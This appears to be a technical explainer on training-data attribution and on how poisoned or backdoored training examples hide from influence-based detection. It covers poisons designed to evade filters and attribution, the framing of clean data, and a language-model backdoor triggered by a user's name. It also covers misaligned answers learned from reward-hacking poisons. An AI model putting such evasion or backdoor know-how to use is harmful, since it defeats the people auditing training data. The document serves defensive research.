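# Manipulating training-data attribution to hide poisoned examples or frame innocent ones

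## How attribution scores are used to find poisoned data, and who might attack them

Training-data attribution methods score how much each example in a model's training set contributed to a particular output. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines such a method as a function that takes an output of interest and returns one number, called an influence score, for every training example. Engineers use the scores to explain predictions and to find mislabelled data or data that somebody planted to make the model misbehave. Data buyers can use them to decide how much to pay each supplier.

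These uses give people reasons to manipulate the scores. Someone who plants harmful data wants it to escape notice, someone selling data wants it valued highly, and a saboteur may want someone else's data to look like the cause of a failure.

### Poisoning and backdoors

A model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its loss, a measure of its error on the training examples. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore change the model's behaviour. Data poisoning means doing this deliberately, and a poison is a training example that an attacker has inserted or altered to do it. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives the example of a retailer who tries to make a spam filter reject all of a competitor's emails.

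A backdoor is poisoning that makes the model misbehave only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan K and Søgaard (2021) took 1,000 training images of handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, a standard collection of digits, added a trigger to 100 of the zeros and relabelled those images as ones. A model trained on this set can learn that the trigger means "1", and an attacker could then make it misread any new zero by adding the trigger. The model should still classify ordinary zeros correctly, because a general drop in accuracy would reveal the attack.

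Poisoning also works without a trigger. The attacker can choose one unaltered test input as the target and craft poisons specifically to change the model's prediction on it. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested one such attack on a sentiment classifier. With 50 poisons among more than 67,000 training sentences, the classifier mislabeled the target in 97.9% of attempts. Anyone reading through all those sentences is unlikely to find the 50 poisons, which is why there is interest in a score that would rank them at the top of a list.

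### From leaving one example out to an influence score

The most direct way to measure an example's contribution is to train the model again without it. Write $z_i$ for the training example, $z_{\text{test}}$ for the test input together with the label under investigation, $\theta$ for the parameters after normal training, $\theta_{-i}$ for the parameters after training without $z_i$, and $L$ for the loss. The leave-one-out effect is

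$$\text{LOO}(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = L(z_{\text{test}}; \theta_{-i}) - L(z_{\text{test}}; \theta).$$

An example's score is the loss on the test input without the example, minus the loss with it. The score is positive if removing the example raises the loss, which means the example was supporting the output. The formulas below all use this sign convention, as does the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022). Other papers reverse it, such as *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), where a helpful example has a negative influence on the test loss.

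The choice of label matters as much as the sign. To investigate a misclassified input, a defender computes the loss against the label the model gave. For a zero with the trigger, that label is "1". The poisons support it, so they score positive, but they would score negative if the defender used the correct label, "0".

Leave-one-out has three drawbacks. It requires an extra training run for every example. It also understates the influence of examples that have the same effect. For example, if 100 poisoned examples create the same trigger, removing one leaves 99, and the model may behave just as before. Finally, its scores depend on chance in training. Karthikeyan K and Søgaard repeated the calculation on MNIST with different random starting parameters and found an average correlation of only 0.04 between the two sets of scores, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A score from a single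 pair of training runs is therefore weak evidence of an example's general effect.

**Influence functions** avoid the retraining. Koh and Liang took them from robust statistics and applied them to modern classifiers. The idea is to ask how the trained parameters would shift if one example counted very slightly more in the training loss, and then to extrapolate from that small change to complete removal. The calculation needs two objects from calculus. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how those slopes themselves change. For $n$ training examples the estimate is

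$$\text{IF}(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}; \theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i; \theta).$$

Read from right to left, the formula multiplies the gradient of the training example's loss by the inverse Hessian, which converts the example's push on the parameters into the distance they would move. It then takes the dot product with the gradient of the test loss and divides by $n$, since each example has weight $1/n$ in the average. A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It can be large and positive because the two gradients point the same way, or simply because they are long.

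Koh and Liang tested the estimate on a logistic regression model and an MNIST digit it had misclassified. They removed each of the 500 most influential training examples in turn and retrained the model, and the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. Logistic regression suits the method because the derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Deep networks generally satisfy neither condition. When Karthikeyan K and Søgaard varied the starting parameters of a small neural network, influence-function scores from different runs had a correlation of about 0.02.

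**TracIn** tracks the loss throughout training instead of looking only at the end. A training step on example $z_i$ moves the parameters against the gradient of that example's loss, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$. To a first approximation, this lowers the test loss by $\eta$ times the dot product of that gradient and the gradient of the test loss. A positive product means that the step reduced the test loss, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, and a negative one that it raised it. TracIn adds up these reductions over every step on $z_i$ to get the example's total contribution.

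Replaying a whole training run is impractical, so Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed a version that uses only checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that developers save at intervals anyway. With $k$ checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ and learning rates $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_k$, this version, TracInCP, is

$$\text{TracInCP}(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z_i; \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}; \theta_t).$$

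At each checkpoint, TracInCP computes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test input's gradient, multiplies it by the learning rate, and then adds up the results. It doesn't need to invert a Hessian or assume that training has finished. In the MNIST comparison across starting parameters, TracInCP scores had a correlation of 0.78. Garima and colleagues also mislabeled a tenth of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The top fifth of the TracInCP ranking contained over 80% of the mislabeled images, compared with less than half for influence functions and for a third method.

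**TRAK** (Park and colleagues) estimates the effect of leaving each example out of training. It treats the network as linear in its parameters near their trained values, compresses each example's gradient with a random projection, and averages the estimates over several trained models. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows that these approximations can change the exact order of the scores but still separate strong influences from weak ones. The paper shows this mainly for models with fewer parameters than training examples.

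**The Shapley value** comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players. Here the players are the contributors to a training set, and a contributor may be a single example or a company that supplies a million of them. If contributors arrive one at a time and the model is retrained after each arrival, a contributor's marginal gain is the improvement in performance when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of that gain over all possible orders of arrival. Leave-one-out measures only the gain when the contributor comes last. In the digit example, a stamped zero gets credit for the backdoor in the orders where it arrives before the other poisons have taught the model the same thing.

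Calculating Shapley values exactly can require training a model for every possible subset of contributors, so in practice people sample some of the orders in which contributors could be added. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain in their survey that, under Shapley values, a contributor that never changes performance receives zero, and two contributors with the same effect in every combination receive the same amount. Data valuation, which uses attribution to set a price or reward for data, relies heavily on Shapley values because of these guarantees.

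### Tracing a bad output back to its data

Suppose an engineer notices that the digit classifier labels a stamped zero as a 1. She computes the influence of each of the 1,000 training images on that prediction and sorts the images by score, from highest to lowest. If the scores work as intended, the 100 stamped zeros come first. She can then look for what they have in common, trace where they came from, or delete them and retrain the classifier.

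Karthikeyan K and Søgaard tested whether poisoned images score higher than clean ones, averaging the scores over 20 separately trained models to reduce noise. On the MNIST digits, the averaged scores from every method identified the poisons. On a dataset of handwritten letters, only TracIn and a simple comparison of gradient directions identified them. Influence functions failed on the letters, although the attack was the same crude one.

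A ranking does not settle how many examples to delete. If the engineer removes too few, the backdoor survives, and if she removes too many, the model loses good data. Hammoudeh and Lowd let the misbehaving output decide. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Compute the influence of every training example on the suspect output.
2. Subtract the median score from each score and divide by a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot distort.
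3. Delete every example above a cut-off and retrain the model.
4. If the model still makes the same mistake, compute the scores again and repeat.

The loop stops only when the mistake disappears, so success on that one input is guaranteed. A better test is how much clean data the loop deletes and what happens to other inputs. One experiment used a backdoor with 150 poisons in 10,000 photographs, and GAS, an influence score that compares only the directions of gradients. The loop deleted 87.6% of the poisons and 0.5% of the clean images, and the attack's success rate on other images with the trigger fell from 90.5% to 11.9%.

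The search can also begin before anyone has noticed a failure. Hammoudeh and Lowd reason that if an attacker can add only a few examples, each one must strongly influence the model's output on the target. They therefore scan test inputs for any that have an unusual number of highly influential training examples, and treat those inputs as likely targets. Both procedures assume that effective poisons stand out in the attribution scores, so an attacker who can keep them from standing out defeats both.

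Researchers usually compare rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. At any point in the ranked list, precision is the share of the examples so far that are poisons, and recall is the share of all the poisons that have appeared so far. Plotting precision against recall at every point gives the curve. The AUPRC equals 1 when every poison ranks above every clean example. A random order gives roughly the poisons' share of the data, which is 0.1 in the digit example. With a single poison, the AUPRC is one divided by its rank.

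AUPRC falls sharply when clean examples rank near the top. Suppose that 50 clean images come first in the digit ranking, followed by all 100 poisons and then the other 850 clean images. Each poison still outranks 94% of the clean data, but the AUPRC is only about 0.45, and an engineer who inspects the first 50 images finds no poisons. This sensitivity suits the task, since poisons are rare and every false alarm leads to either a wasted inspection or the loss of a good example.

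### Who might attack the scores

The formulas show where an attacker can intervene. An influence score depends on a training example, a test input and a model's parameters. A supplier's score also depends on who counts as a separate supplier and what each one reports.

| What the attacker controls | What this changes in the calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | The training example's gradient, and what the model learns from it | Someone who posts images on a site from which a developer collects data |
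| The test input that triggers the inquiry | The test gradient, and with it the whole ranking | A user who submits an altered image, or who chooses which failure to report |
| The training of the model | The parameters and checkpoints that enter the formula | A contractor who trains a model and delivers it with its checkpoints |
| The accounts and reports through which data arrives | The list of contributors and what each appears to have supplied | A seller who divides one dataset among several accounts |

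One person may hold several of these positions. A backdoor attacker normally has some control over both the training data and the test input, because the trigger must appear in each. An attacker who poisons the data to target an unaltered test input needs some control over only the training data.

Attackers also differ in what they know. Hammoudeh and Lowd assume a well-informed attacker, who knows any pre-trained parameters from which training starts and, where relevant, the training settings and the clean data. This attacker does not know the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training, and so must craft poisons that work on average over many possible runs. An attacker without access to the victim's model can train a surrogate model and use it to prepare the attack. The hardest attacker to defend against is an adaptive one, who knows the detection method and designs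 the attack against it. The 87.6% above is only weak evidence about that case, since the backdoor in that test was built without regard to influence scores.

Finally, attacks differ in their goal. An attacker who wants to hide poisons needs them to rank low. The attacker can lower the poisons' scores or, as in the digit example, raise 50 clean images above them, which fills the top of the list with clean images even if the poisons' scores never change. Inflation means raising the measured influence or value of one's own data, usually for payment. Framing means making clean data appear responsible for harm, so that the defender deletes it or blames its supplier. Hammoudeh and Lowd foresaw a version of framing in which planted examples cause their loop to delete far too much, and they suggested having a person examine the case once deletions pass a set limit.

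A high score brings suspicion in poison detection and payment in data valuation, so the same technique can serve opposite goals. Sellers can raise the scores of their own data to earn more, and saboteurs can raise the scores of someone else's data to make it look suspicious. Lowering scores can hide a poisoner's examples or reduce a competitor's earnings. The attacker has to target the right outputs, because a defender measures influence on a mistake, whereas a buyer typically measures it on correct answers to a set of test questions. An image of a zero stamped with the trigger that ranks first in a backdoor investigation may be worth nothing to a buyer whose test images never contain the trigger.

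## Why a harmful example can receive a low score

A poisoned example can rank below thousands of harmless ones even if its maker did not try to evade training-data attribution. This is partly because "influence" has more than one meaning. An investigator wants to know which examples caused the misbehaviour, but the leave-one-out effect measures what changes when a single example is removed, and influence functions only approximate that effect. A poisoned example can therefore score low because the approximation is poor, or because removing it alone would change little even though it helped cause the misbehaviour.

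### Poisons that the model fits well

Hammoudeh and Lowd built an attribution test that should have been easy. They added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST, all labelled "airplane", to 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and airplanes. Networks trained on the photographs alone sorted MNIST digits into the two classes almost at random. Networks trained with the zeros as well classified every new zero as an airplane, so the added zeros were clearly the cause.

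They then trained 30 networks and computed the influence of every training image on a new zero. They tried four standard methods, including influence functions and TracInCP, and none consistently ranked the training zeros among the five most influential images. Influence functions ranked frogs highest, although the label under investigation was "airplane".

The zeros receive low scores because their gradients are small. They look nothing like the photographs, so a network quickly learns to classify them with high confidence. Its loss on them is often several orders of magnitude smaller than its loss on many of the photographs, and the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Influence functions, TracIn and TracInCP all multiply by the training example's gradient, so they give a low score to any example the model already fits well. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty.

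The logistic loss, a common choice for two-class problems, shows the size of the effect. If the model gives probability $p$ to an example's label, the loss is $-\ln p$, and its slope with respect to the model's output has size $1-p$. At $p = 0.5$ the loss is 0.69 and the slope is 0.5. At $p = 0.999$ both are about 0.001, so the slope is 500 times smaller. This slope is one of the two factors in the gradient:

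$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a} \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta},$$

where $a$ is the model's output and $\ell$ is the loss as a function of that output.

Hammoudeh and Lowd prove a general version for models with a single output. Their theorem requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere and that either always decreases or is symmetric around zero. For any such loss,

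$$\ell(a) < \ell(a') \;\Rightarrow\; \left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}(a)\right| < \left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}(a')\right|.$$

When a loss always decreases as the output grows, and its curve bends upwards, a lower loss means a larger output and a slope closer to zero. A symmetric loss behaves the same way on each side of its minimum. The theorem covers only the first factor of the gradient, and models with more than two classes allow some exceptions. In the experiment, however, the ratio of gradient sizes between the zeros and the photographs closely followed the losses.

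Methods that use only the final parameters are affected most, because the model has fitted the poisons by the end of training. TracInCP did best of the four standard methods, since it includes checkpoints at which the loss on the zeros was still high. The original TracIn, which counts an example only at the steps that use it, did worse than TracInCP. The median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude within a single pass through the data, so two identical zeros could receive very different scores depending on when each was used.

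The same bias raises the rank of some clean examples. Noisy or difficult examples still have large gradients at the end of training, which inflates their scores. *TAKE* (2026), a paper on condensing text datasets, calls this "hard-sample bias". An engineer who works down the ranking may have to check many odd but clean examples before reaching a poisoned one.

### Comparing directions instead of sizes

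Hammoudeh and Lowd's repair, which they call renormalisation, is to divide each gradient by its length. Applied to TracInCP, it gives GAS:

$$\text{GAS}(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \eta_t\, \frac{\nabla L(z_i; \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}; \theta_t)}{\lVert \nabla L(z_i; \theta_t) \rVert \, \lVert \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}; \theta_t) \rVert}.$$

Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose the test gradient is (1, 0), a poison's gradient is (0.01, 0) and a clean photograph's gradient is (3, 4). The dot products are 0.01 and 3, so TracInCP ranks the photograph first. The cosines are 1 and 0.6, so GAS ranks the poison first. Dividing by the length of the test gradient also matters, because otherwise a few checkpoints with high test loss can dominate the sum.

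In the frog-and-airplane test, renormalisation improved all four methods and raised AUPRC by up to 25 times. The five highest-ranked images were then consistently zeros, and GAS gave the best ranking. Renormalisation also improved results on published attacks. The table shows the range of average AUPRC that Hammoudeh and Lowd measured across several versions of three of these attacks.

| Attack | Influence functions | TracInCP | GAS |
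|---|---|---|---|
| Text poisoning, eight target film reviews | 0.002–0.007 | 0.009–0.628 | 0.985–1.000 |
| Speech backdoor, ten pairs of spoken digits | 0.350–0.847 | 0.301–0.898 | 0.876–1.000 |
| Image backdoor, six combinations of trigger and classes | 0.042–0.170 | 0.264–0.809 | 0.738–0.999 |

A few layers with large gradients can also distort an example's score. In the image network, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length, so the cosine mostly compared those two layers. A variant of GAS that normalises each layer separately gave a higher AUPRC in all six versions of the image backdoor.

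Other researchers have adopted cosines for similar reasons. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that LESS, which selects examples for fine-tuning a language model, uses cosines so that long answers do not dominate the ranking through the size of their gradients. An earlier method, RelatIF, also scales down examples with large losses, but it works only with influence functions. It also needs a separate calculation for every training example, each of which can take hours, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd.

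GAS scores no longer estimate how much the test loss would change, because an example that barely moved the model can score as high as one that moved it a great deal. This is tolerable when searching for suspicious examples but would make the scores a poor basis for payment. To check whether renormalised rankings identify groups of examples that matter, Hammoudeh and Lowd deleted the training images with the highest scores for ordinary test images and measured how often retrained models misclassified those test images. Renormalised scores did at least as well as the originals at every share of deleted data. This experiment did not include an adaptive attacker, who could design poisons whose gradients point away from the target's.

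### Poisons with high leverage

Influence functions can also underestimate an example whose gradient is large. The error is easiest to see in a model with one parameter. Fit a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, by least squares to nine clean points at (1, 1) and one poison at (9, −9). The clean points alone would give a slope of 1. With the poison, the slope is

$$\theta = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2} = \frac{9 - 81}{9 + 81} = -0.8.$$

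Removing the poison therefore moves the slope by 1.8.

The influence function predicts only a tenth of the true change in slope. With half the squared error as the loss, the poison's gradient at the fitted slope is 16.2 and the Hessian, summed over the ten points, is 90, so the predicted change is 16.2/90 = 0.18. This is too small because the poison itself contributes 81 of the 90. Without the poison, the Hessian is 9, which gives the true change of 16.2/9 = 1.8.

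An example's leverage, $h$, is the share of the curvature it supplies. The poison's leverage is 81/90 = 0.9, and dividing the influence function's prediction by $1 - h$ gives the right answer, 0.18/0.1 = 1.8. A clean point has a leverage of only 1/90, so its estimate hardly changes. Without the correction, the poison looks nine times as influential as a clean point, but its true effect is 89 times that of a clean point.

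Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, use this correction to estimate the effect of removing one example or many. It is particularly cheap in generalized linear models, which pass a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed function. For logistic regression, the rescaled influence function is

$$\text{RIF}_i = \frac{\text{IF}_i}{1 - h_i}, \qquad h_i = \hat{y}_i (1 - \hat{y}_i)\, x_i^{\top} H^{-1} x_i,$$

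where $x_i$ is the example's list of features, $\hat{y}_i$ is the probability the model predicts for it, and $H$ is the summed Hessian. Here $\text{IF}_i$ and $\text{RIF}_i$ are estimated changes in the parameters, from which the change in a prediction or a loss follows. In the line example the correction is exact. In logistic regression it is an approximation, because the curvature also changes as the parameters move.

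The correction matters most when a model has many parameters relative to its data. In ordinary linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so a model with 10 parameters and 10,000 examples has an average leverage of 0.001. With 5,000 parameters, the average would be 0.5, and a typical uncorrected estimate would be about half the true value.

If all examples had the same leverage, the ranking would stay the same and only the sizes of the scores would be wrong. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest that similar leverages explain why influence functions often order groups of examples correctly while underestimating their effects. But when they removed groups of images from the training data of a cat-and-dog classifier, plain influence functions misordered some of the groups, while the rescaled version remained accurate. A poisoned example with unusual features may well have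 unusually high leverage.

Another experiment tested a simple poisoning attack on a classifier of trucks and automobiles. A randomly chosen test image was added to the training set with the wrong label, such as an automobile labelled "truck", and a logistic regression model was trained on that set. The predicted effect of removing the image was then compared with the result of retraining without it. The rescaled predictions were close to the true effects, but predictions without rescaling tended to be too small.

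This is a favourable case, since the attacker simply plants a mislabelled copy of the target. The experiment also measured how accurately the effect was estimated, not how high the poison would rank in a search. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect their method to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

Rescaling does not generally remove the low-loss penalty. When the model predicts an example with near certainty, $\hat{y}_i(1 - \hat{y}_i)$ is close to zero, which tends to make the leverage small and the correction slight. GAS would help little in the line example. With only one parameter, every cosine is 1 or −1, so the poison at (9, −9) would score the same as a mild outlier at (1, −1).

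### Poisons that can replace one another

Suppose the attacker now adds a second copy of the poison at (9, −9). The fitted slope falls from −0.8 to about −0.89. Removing either copy returns it to −0.8, a change of about 0.09, while removing both returns it to 1, a change of about 1.89. The two leave-one-out effects add up to only a tenth of the joint effect. The second copy makes the model slightly worse and cuts the first copy's leave-one-out effect from 1.8 to about 0.09.

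These low scores are exact leave-one-out effects, so a better estimator would only reproduce them. The rescaled influence function also gives 0.09 for each copy. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that adding up rescaled estimates gives a good approximation for a group when the gradients and curvature of different examples barely overlap. Their proof doesn't cover identical poisons, whose gradients and curvature overlap completely.

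Redundancy also makes the low-loss penalty worse. Training on each poison helps the model fit the others, so the loss on each one decreases. In the frog-and-airplane test, any single zero was easy to fit partly because the training set contained 149 others with the same pattern.

Comparing gradient directions handles duplicates better, because copies have the same gradient direction however many there are. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested a surplus of poisons by putting 1,000 backdoored images into a training set of 10,000, with triggers at half their usual maximum strength. They measured how well each method ranked only the 100 least influential poisons. AUPRC fell to nearly zero for most standard methods but stayed high for GAS. Shapley values also give copies some credit, which creates other problems when scores determine payment.

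Finding most of a redundant set of poisons may not be enough to repair the model. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Goel and colleagues on BadNet, a backdoor triggered by a small patch. Deleting a random half of the poisons and retraining did not remove the backdoor, but deleting all of them did. In Li and colleagues' own experiments, a backdoor triggered by a faint pattern across the whole image survived unless the defender deleted nearly every poison.

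### Missed poisons in deep networks

Li and colleagues measured how well influence functions find ordinary poisons. They trained ResNet18, a deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, 1% of the data. The attacks were the patch, the faint pattern, and Witches' Brew, which makes imperceptible changes to training images and leaves their labels correct. Each influence-based detection method received one misclassified test image and flagged the training images whose scores passed a threshold. The methods included TRAK and EK-FAC, which approximates the inverse Hessian so that influence functions can run on large networks.

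EK-FAC caught 67.1% of the patch poisons, but only 2.8% of the images it flagged were poisons. On Witches' Brew, it caught 17.4% of the poisons, and 0.8% of the images it flagged were poisons. TRAK caught 49.8% of the Witches' Brew poisons, but only 1.0% of the images it flagged were poisons. Picking images at random would have given the same rate, since 1% of all the training images were poisons.

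Δ-Influence addresses this problem by measuring how scores change when the test input changes. It computes each training image's influence on the misclassified image, using the label the model gave. It then blurs, rotates or recolours the test image, pairs it with a random label and computes the scores again. A poisoned image teaches the model to associate a particular pattern with a particular label, so its score drops sharply when the test image and label change. The scores of clean images usually change less, and in no consistent direction. The method repeats this with several alterations and flags a training image only if its score drops far enough in nearly all of them.

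Li and colleagues tested the two kinds of change separately on the patch backdoor:

| Change to the test input | Share of poisons caught | Share of flagged images that were poisons |
|---|---|---|
| New label only | 97.5% | 4.0% |
| Altered image only | 68.9% | 14.4% |
| Both | 99.1% | 17.6% |

Changing the label contributes most to finding the poisons, and altering the image reduces false alarms. After the researchers deleted the flagged images and retrained the model, all three attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has more classes. EK-FAC achieved this in only three of the six cases.

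Δ-Influence flagged nearly five clean images for every patch poison on CIFAR-10, and its thresholds needed tuning on validation data. Its results also depend on the test input. When Li and colleagues used a known Witches' Brew poison from the training set instead of the misclassified test image, the CIFAR-10 attack still succeeded. The method also keeps the low-loss penalty, because the change in a score is still proportional to the length of the training example's gradient. A poison with a tiny gradient will therefore show only a tiny drop.

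The Witches' Brew results also cast doubt on judging a detection method by the share of poisons it catches. On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence caught only 19.4% of them, yet deleting the images it flagged reduced the attack's success rate to 0%. Deleting the other 80.6% of the poisons left it at 100%. Li and colleagues conclude that a few poisons caused nearly all of the attack's effect. If they are right, the other poisons contributed little and could not replace those few, so their low scores were correct.

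However, the comparison is not quite even. The method's precision was 3.3%, so the flagged set contained roughly 2,800 clean images and fewer than 100 poisons, while the other set contained only poisons. Some of those clean images may have helped the attack.

### Poisons that work only alongside clean data

A poison's effect can depend on clean data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poisons that did little or nothing until the researchers added clean examples of the same kind. In their main experiment, they told the language model Qwen3-8B to respond only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. Earlier work had shown that a trait can pass from one copy of a model to another through seemingly unrelated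 data like this.

Here, the model fine-tuned on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then mixed those lists with 100,000 clean lists that the original model had written for other users. The model trained on this mixture answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the prompts that did not. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training does not explain the difference. Even with twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German answers was at most 4.0%.

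Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisons, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so either could account for the German. The model can fit the data with a smaller change by linking German to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation, and so the trait stays hidden. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait. Once they are in the training set, the name is the only explanation left. The share of the trait that appears on prompts with the trigger is

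$$T = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, and $a$ is much the smaller. With the paper's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisons give $T = 0.03$ on their own and $T = 0.76$ with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. Unrelated clean data, with $q = 0$, leaves $T$ at 0.03. In the experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions did indeed bring the German rate back to 0%.

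The effect appeared in other settings too:

- **Bird names.** The poisons were 600 requests from Michael for the name of a bird, each paired with an obsolete name from a 19th-century book. After fine-tuning on these alone, Qwen3-8B adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. With 20,000 clean examples, which used names from the same book that are still current, the rate was 71.9%.
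- **Cheating on tasks.** The poisons were answers that exploited the way a task was graded, under a prompt that asked the model to do so. Trained on these alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when the same prompt was present. When four-fifths of the training set was clean, the rate was 15.7%.
- **Digits.** The poisons were 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled "7". A small classifier then read 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. After the researchers added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, it did so for 60.5%.

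In the digit experiment, the clean data spread an existing backdoor to more classes. The classifier read nearly all patched images of 0 to 4 as 7s with or without the clean data. The other experiments fine-tuned two small language models on poisons the researchers had built, so they do not show how often the effect arises in large-scale training. The regression model is also incomplete, because it cannot explain why about 50,000 poisons were enough without any clean data for the other language model, Gemma-3-4b-it.

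Clarke and colleagues measured how the trained models behaved but did not compute influence scores in these experiments, so the consequences for attribution are an inference. If all the poisoned lists count as one contributor and all the clean lists as another, either contributor alone produces a German rate of 0%, and together they produce 72%. If a contributor's score is the rate it produces alone, both score 0. If it is the drop caused by removing that contributor, each scores 72, for a total of 144. The Shapley value gives each 36, which adds up to the correct total but assigns half the responsibility to harmless data. No pair of fixed scores can predict all three results by addition.

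Some attribution methods guarantee that their scores add up to the correct total. Garima and colleagues show that, in an idealised version of TracIn that processes one example at a time, the influences of all training examples add up exactly to the fall in test loss. This holds even when examples interact, because the scores only divide up the fall in loss during one training run. They do not predict what would happen in a run with different data.

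An auditor who tests a supplier's 5,000 lists in isolation could therefore correctly find them harmless, but they would become harmful once a developer merged them with clean lists. Scores computed on the merged data are more likely to expose the poisons, because removing all of them would also remove the German. Removing them one at a time would probably reveal little, because about 500 poisons were enough for Qwen3-8B to learn the trait alongside 100,000 clean lists.

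## Poisons designed to score low

A poison can score low by accident, but an adaptive attacker can also design it to do so. The same examples must teach the model the misbehaviour and get ordinary scores from the attribution method used to search for them.

### Attacks on earlier filters

Attackers faced this problem before defenders turned to influence scores, because a common early defence removes unusual examples before training. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents three attacks that get past many such filters, including those based on an example's distance from its nearest neighbours, on its training loss, and on singular-value decomposition, which picks out examples that depart from the main patterns in the data. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's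 from 12% to 29%. Many older attacks, designed without filters in mind, failed against the same defences, so stopping only those attacks is weak evidence that a filter will stop stronger ones.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) traces the weakness to an assumption that poisons lie far from clean data. An attacker can break this assumption by placing poisons close to one another, or by optimising them to evade the filter. A poison must have a low loss to pass a filter based on training loss, and the penalty that keeps its loss low would probably also hide it from influence functions and TracInCP.

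Later work started from a known failure instead of screening all the data in advance. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, trace a misclassified input back to the poisons behind it, but they judge training examples in groups:

1. For every training example, compute the gradient that would push the model towards a "know nothing" answer, with equal probability for every class. Examples with similar gradients have had similar effects on the model.
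2. Split the examples into two clusters according to these gradients.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model to forget one cluster and retain everything else. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original, treat the cluster as innocent and set it aside.
4. Repeat with the remaining examples until no innocent cluster is left.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisons, and it found at least 96.8% of all poisons. Influence functions scored below 69% on both measures against a patch backdoor in CIFAR-10. Shan and colleagues attribute the lower scores to each poison's small contribution, which is less of a problem for a method that removes whole groups.

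They then gave attackers full knowledge of the training data, the model's architecture and the gradient calculation, and let them change each input value by up to 10%. One attacker moved the poisons' gradients towards those of the nearest clean examples. Another added "helper" examples whose gradients filled the gap between poisons and clean data, and a third tried to split the poisons into two clusters. The table shows results for a face-recognition backdoor and for Bullseye Polytope, which targets a single unaltered image. Each cell gives the value without the countermeasure, then the value at the strongest setting at which the attack still worked.

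| Countermeasure and attack | Attack success rate | Share of flagged examples that were poisons | Share of poisons found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise, face backdoor | 99.5% → 28.3% | 99.5% → 95.9% | 98.9% → 96.7% |
| Disguise, Bullseye Polytope | 86.1% → 8.7% | 98.4% → 95.9% | 96.8% → 95.1% |
| 10,000 helpers, face backdoor | 99.8% → 21.0% | 99.8% → 94.1% | 99.9% → 98.7% |
| 10 helpers, Bullseye Polytope | 86.1% → 13.1% | 98.4% → 94.3% | 96.8% → 96.6% |

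Disguise and helpers cut the attack's success rate to 28.3% without hiding the poisons. An attacker with unlimited attempts might accept that rate, but each success would still expose nearly all the poisons. Splitting the face backdoor kept its success rate above 97% but also failed to hide the poisons. The distance between the two clusters stopped growing at about 25, compared with about 435 between poisons and clean data, and the method still found about 97% of the poisons. It found over 92% even when the attacker used a countermeasure and poisoned half of the training set.

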